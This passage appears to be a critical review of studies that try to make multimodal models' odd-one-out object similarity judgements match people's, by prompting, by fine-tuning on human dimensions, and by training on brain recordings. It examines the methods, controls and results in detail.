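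## Prompting and training models to use human dimensions

Trying to close a gap between a model's judgements and people's can help to identify its cause, which comparison alone may not show. If one extra sentence in the prompt makes a model group a strawberry with a fire engine, the model probably already had the information that both are red. If the gap closes only after training on human judgements, the model may have lacked that information or had it but tended not to use it.

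So far, having a model reason before it answers has raised its agreement with people by 12 to 18 percentage points, while training on human dimensions has added at most 5 more.

### Pointing a model to an attribute

Du and colleagues tried prompting in their supplement. ChatGPT-3.5 made the same choice as people on one triplet once they told it to focus on redness or colour. On another, people had relied mainly on whether the objects were artificial, and Gemini Pro Vision made the same choice when the prompt gave "human-made" and "artificial" as the criteria. The team concludes that explicit guidance can help bring model reasoning closer to human reasoning.

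Two selected triplets are weak evidence for that, and the supplement gives no accuracy for a larger set. The researchers also had to know which attribute had mattered to people on each triplet. Telling a model to focus on colour every time would probably raise its agreement with people on the triplets they judge by colour and lower it on the rest.

Du and colleagues proposed training models on triplets together with the human choice and the dimension behind it. Two members of the team have since done this with new colleagues.

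### Turning dimensions into training examples

For each human choice, E and colleagues (2026) use the relevance score to find the most influential of the 66 dimensions. The score measures how much deleting a dimension changes the probability of that choice. They then give Qwen2.5-72B, a text-only model, the names of the three objects, a short description of each and the name of the dimension, and ask it for an analysis of up to 200 words. Each training example contains the photographs, a description of each object, the analysis and the human choice.

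The team made 80,000 of these examples, using about 2% of the human trials available for training. They added about 229,000 examples of other tasks, such as captioning pictures, so that the models would keep their general abilities. They then fine-tuned several multimodal models on the mixture.

The paper's formula can select a dimension that makes the human choice less likely, because it scores each dimension by the absolute change in that choice's probability when the dimension is deleted. In the toy example from the first section, 22% of people reject the banana and put the strawberry with the fire engine. Deleting red lowers the probability of that choice by 0.14, but deleting food raises it by 0.41. The formula therefore selects food as the reason for a choice that only redness supports. This could happen often, because more than a third of individual human choices differ from the human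 embedding's most likely answer.

The model that writes the analysis also isn't given the person's choice, so its text can contradict the answer that follows. In one example from the paper, with a corset, bacon and a piggy bank, the analysis rates the bacon as a food and the other two as having little to do with food. That would make the bacon the odd one out, but the answer at the end is that the corset is clearly the most different.

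E and colleagues had another model, Kimi K3, grade a sample of the analyses. It rated 93% as faithful to the assigned dimension, but only 73% as factually correct, 70% as logically valid and 55% as free of forced connections. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote the analyses, 81% were factually correct and 62% were free of forced connections. Yet training on these analyses gave almost the same agreement with people (56.5%, compared with 56.8%). The team takes this as a sign that the method is robust, but it could also mean that the exact content of the analyses matters little.

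### Reasoning before answering

The main test evaluated three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL on 453,642 triplets that the team had kept out of training. The table shows how often each model matched the human choice. The noise ceiling is 68.7%.

| Qwen3-VL | Untuned, answering at once | Untuned, reasoning first | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 41.5% | 53.4% | 56.8% |
| 8B | 40.5% | 52.3% | 57.0% |
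| 30B | 37.1% | 55.4% | 56.2% |

Reasoning before answering raises agreement with people by 12 points for the two smaller models and 18 for the largest. The 30B model agrees with people least of the three when it answers at once and most when it reasons first, so a researcher who used only the short prompt might conclude that larger models are less human-like. Without tuning, the 30B model covers 11% of the distance from chance to the ceiling with the short prompt and 62% when it reasons first.

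The gap between a model's judgements and people's therefore depends heavily on how researchers ask the question. Du et al. and Studdiford et al. both had their models answer without reasoning first. Those models might have agreed with people more after reasoning, although the effect may not be the same size in other models as in Qwen3-VL.

It is less clear why reasoning helps. Describing each photograph makes the model identify the objects first, which may lead it to rely more on what they are than on how they look. Reasoning could also weaken a preference for certain answer positions, like the one Athreya and Malladi saw in small models. Adding the objects' names to the short prompt would test the first explanation, and changing the order of the photographs would test the second. The scoring required an exact match, so a short reply in an unexpected format would count as a disagreement,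 which may also explain some of the gap.

Whatever the reason, reasoning first does not make the procedure more like the human one, since crowd workers typically chose within seconds.

Compared with untuned models that reason first, training added 3.4 points for the 4B model, 4.7 for the 8B and only 0.8 for the 30B. On a sixth of the test triplets, training raised agreement from 56.6% to 59.3% for Qwen2.5-VL 7B and from 55.8% to 57.3% for Google's Gemma 3 12B. E and colleagues suspect that the Qwen3-VL models level off near 57% because each training example uses a single dimension, while people weigh several. They expect agreement to rise further with more examples and more dimensions per example.

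Even 57% may be closer to human behaviour than the ceiling suggests, because two people usually agree less often than that ceiling. With a ceiling of 68.7%, the rate of agreement between two people must lie between 52% and 69%. It would be 52% if every triplet had a 68.7% majority and the other answers split evenly, and 69% if people were unanimous on some triplets and split evenly three ways on the rest. The trained models may therefore match a person about as often as another person would. The actual rate can be calculated from the repeated triplets in the human data.

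The team also tested Centaur, a 70-billion-parameter language model that other researchers had fine-tuned on data from many psychology experiments. It matched the human choice on 52.0% of the triplets, slightly less often than the untuned Qwen3-VL models did when they reasoned before answering. Centaur works with experiments described in words, so it presumably did not see the photographs, which makes the comparison somewhat unfair.

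### Naming the dimension without training

E and colleagues also tested whether prompting could replace training. For each triplet, they told the untuned 4B model to reason from the perspective of the dimension they had selected for the human choice. Agreement fell from 53.4% to 49.0%. When they instead listed all 66 dimensions and let the model pick one or more, agreement was 52.7%. They conclude that a model has to internalise the dimensions through training.

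A simpler explanation for part of the drop is that, with these prompts, the model often got stuck in a loop, listing everything an object was not ("not metallic, not artificial, not food-related") until it reached the length limit. The team appears to have counted these replies as errors and does not say how many there were. If 8% of the replies failed and the rest matched people as often as under the ordinary reasoning prompt, agreement with people would be 49%. If 14% failed, the completed replies would match people as often as those of the trained model.

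The hint could also mislead the model. If a model were told to think about food when comparing the corset, bacon and piggy bank, it would sensibly reject the bacon, while the person had rejected the corset. So the result does not contradict the examples from Du and colleagues, in which the named attribute favoured the human choice. A better test would name a dimension only if deleting it makes the human choice less likely, and would report the failed replies separately.

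### Do the dimensions explain the gain?

Training may have helped simply because the models learned from 80,000 human answers. Showing that the dimensions helped requires a control trained on those answers alone. The appendix reports such a control, but only for Qwen2.5-VL 7B, while the other controls use Qwen3-VL 4B.

| Training examples contain | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Qwen3-VL 4B |
|---|---|---|
| No training, reasoning first | 56.6% | 53.4% |
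| Choice only | 56.2% | |
| Dimension label and choice | | 42.8% |
| Generic reasoning and choice | | 47.6% |
| Dimension-based reasoning and choice | 59.3% | 56.8% |

Qwen2.5-VL 7B scored 3.1 points lower when trained on choices alone than when it also learned from the analyses. The difference is too large to be explained by which triplets were used for testing. This is the study's best evidence that the analyses help, but it comes from one model.

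E and colleagues present the 56.2% agreement as a failure of choice-only training, because the untuned model does as well when it reasons first. But a model trained only on choices presumably answers without reasoning, and the paper doesn't report how well the untuned Qwen2.5-VL does without reasoning. If its agreement is then near 40%, like that of the Qwen3-VL models, training on choices alone raised it by about 16 points. In that case, the model would have learned most of what it could about people's choices without being trained on any dimensions.

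The two versions also received different amounts of human information. The choice-only model learned from 80,000 human answers. The analyses use dimensions that SPoSE extracted from 4.1 million answers, so they also contain some information about the other choices. The 3.1-point difference could therefore reflect more human data rather than a better grasp of people's reasons. Training another model on choices alone, but on many more of them, would help separate these explanations.

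The controls with Qwen3-VL 4B are harder to interpret. A model trained to give only a label and an answer has no chance to reason, so its 42.8% should be compared with the 41.5% the untuned model reaches when answering immediately. Training on generic reasoning made the model about 6 points worse than no training, which suggests that something was wrong with those examples. Doing better than that control therefore doesn't show that the dimensions caused the improvement. Analyses of the same length about a randomly chosen dimension would be a stronger control, especially if the team ran every condition on the same model.

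The test also does not show that the models learned a general way of comparing things, because the test triplets were new combinations of objects that had appeared in training. With 80,000 training triplets and 1,854 objects, each object appears in about 129 examples on average, enough for a model to learn, for instance, which objects people tend to group with a corset. Testing the models on objects left out of training would show whether the effect extends to new objects.

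E and colleagues claim that their models learn both what people choose and why. A direct test would be to check how often a trained model's written reasoning uses the dimension that mattered most to people. This would still be incomplete evidence, because a model's stated reason may not be what determined its answer.

### Effects beyond single choices

Training also brought the models' similarity matrices closer to the human one. For 48 objects, the correlation with the human matrix rose from 0.73 to 0.81 in Qwen2.5-VL 7B and from 0.82 to 0.85 in Qwen3-VL 4B, compared with 0.65 for Centaur. Before training, Qwen3-VL 4B had a higher correlation than Qwen2.5-VL 7B, even though it picked the same odd one out as humans less often. This is possible because the matrix averages over many triplets.

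The effects on general ability were mixed. All three Qwen3-VL models improved by 3 to 4 points on MMMU, a set of university-level questions with pictures. On MMBench, a broader test of image understanding, the 8B model barely changed, while the 4B lost 1.6 points and the 30B lost 3.6. Scores on some types of MMBench questions changed more than these averages. On questions about spatial relationships, the 4B model fell from 67% to 49% and the 30B from 74% to 64%, while all three sizes improved on questions about physical properties.

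These changes may have little to do with human dimensions, since three quarters of the training examples came from other tasks. A model trained only on those examples would show how much they contributed. That model would also be a useful control for the triplets, because the mixture included 10,682 image comparisons from DreamSim, a project on human judgements of visual similarity.

E and colleagues compared the models with brain activity by using searchlight analysis on the same four people's recordings as Du and colleagues. They took Qwen3-VL's internal activity just after it had processed each photograph, which avoids the CLIP step that made the earlier results hard to interpret. Similarity patterns in the trained 4B model matched brain activity better than those in the untuned one, particularly in areas for bodies, faces and places.

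The published maps can't show where the match got worse, however, because the team set all negative changes to almost zero. They say these changes were tiny and came from computational noise. But noise also produces small positive changes. If half the locations changed by +0.01 and half by −0.01, the true average would be zero, but the average on the map would be +0.005. Maps showing both positive and negative changes, and a comparison with the choice-only model, would make the result much more informative.

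### Training on brain signals

In *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025), Chen, Qi and colleagues used brain activity to train models, not just to check them. The models were image encoders, including CLIP and SimCLR, rather than language models. The fMRI data came from three people who had viewed 1,250 photographs. The researchers trained the models on 150 categories and tested them on another 50.

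Their method tries to give the model's image vectors the same pattern of distances as the brain responses. First, it matches images with brain responses. Then it compares distances within each set and adjusts the networks to reduce the mismatch. For two matched items i and k, the mismatch is

½ × [distance in the model(i,k) − distance in the brain(i,k)]²

If a swan and an owl are 0.6 apart in the model but 0.2 apart in the brain, the mismatch is 0.08, and training moves the two animals closer together in the model. The training uses no odd-one-out judgements or dimension names.

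Chen and colleagues then tested the models on the THINGS triplets. Agreement with people rose from 43.7% to 49.9%, averaged over models trained on each of the three people's data. This is a harder test of generalisation than the one for Qwen3-VL, because most of the 1,854 objects could not have been among the 150 training categories.

The 43.7% may not be the same model's score before training. The statistical section links the comparison to an untrained CLIP-large and a trained CLIP-base, a smaller model. If so, the 6.2-point difference also reflects the difference between the two models, and training alone could have had a larger or smaller effect.

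The brain signals may not account for all of the gain either. The training procedure also uses category labels to decide which images and brain responses belong together. After training, the correlation between CLIP's category similarities and those in WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy, rose from 0.64 to about 0.70. Stronger broad categories alone would raise agreement on many triplets. Repeating the training with shuffled brain responses but correct labels would show how much the recordings add.

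### What each intervention can test

Prompting is the most direct way to investigate a gap between an existing model's choices and people's, because it leaves the model unchanged. If the model makes human-like choices when given a neutral request to reason, the results from a short prompt underestimated its ability. If it makes them only when the prompt names colour, it can use colour but doesn't do so by default. Failure is harder to interpret, since the model may have misinterpreted the instruction or, like Qwen3-VL 4B, never finished its answer.

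Training changes the model, so its success is weaker evidence about what the original model lacked. A model that learns to pair red objects may already have encoded their colours before training. The amount of training needed could help show whether it had. If a few hundred examples were enough for the model to use colour when judging objects it had not trained on, it had probably already learned about their colours.

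Training can serve other purposes. E and colleagues want models whose decisions people can inspect, while Chen and colleagues want models that generalise better to new categories. Other teams train directly on similarity judgements, as AligNet does for vision models. *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception* (2025) applies the idea to 250 short videos of two people interacting. It trains a video model to fit both individual odd-one-out choices and the whole similarity matrix at the same time.

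More human-like judgements are not always better. Two of the 66 dimensions are labelled "feminine (stereotypical)" and "masculine (stereotypical)", and E and colleagues warn that their method could pass on these stereotypes. Brain recordings from three people are an even narrower basis for making models more human-like, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that brain responses differ between individuals.

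People's similarity judgements also change with context, which a single set of learned similarities cannot capture. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) adds a fourth picture as context for the odd-one-out choice. It notes that models already tuned to human similarity judgements may not handle this task, and proposes a model that recalculates the similarities for each context.

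These training results don't show whether the missing colour dimensions can be restored, because overall agreement combines triplets that depend on colour with many more that depend on category. E and colleagues could check this by comparing Qwen3-VL's choices on the triplets that people judge mainly by redness, under both prompts and before and after training.
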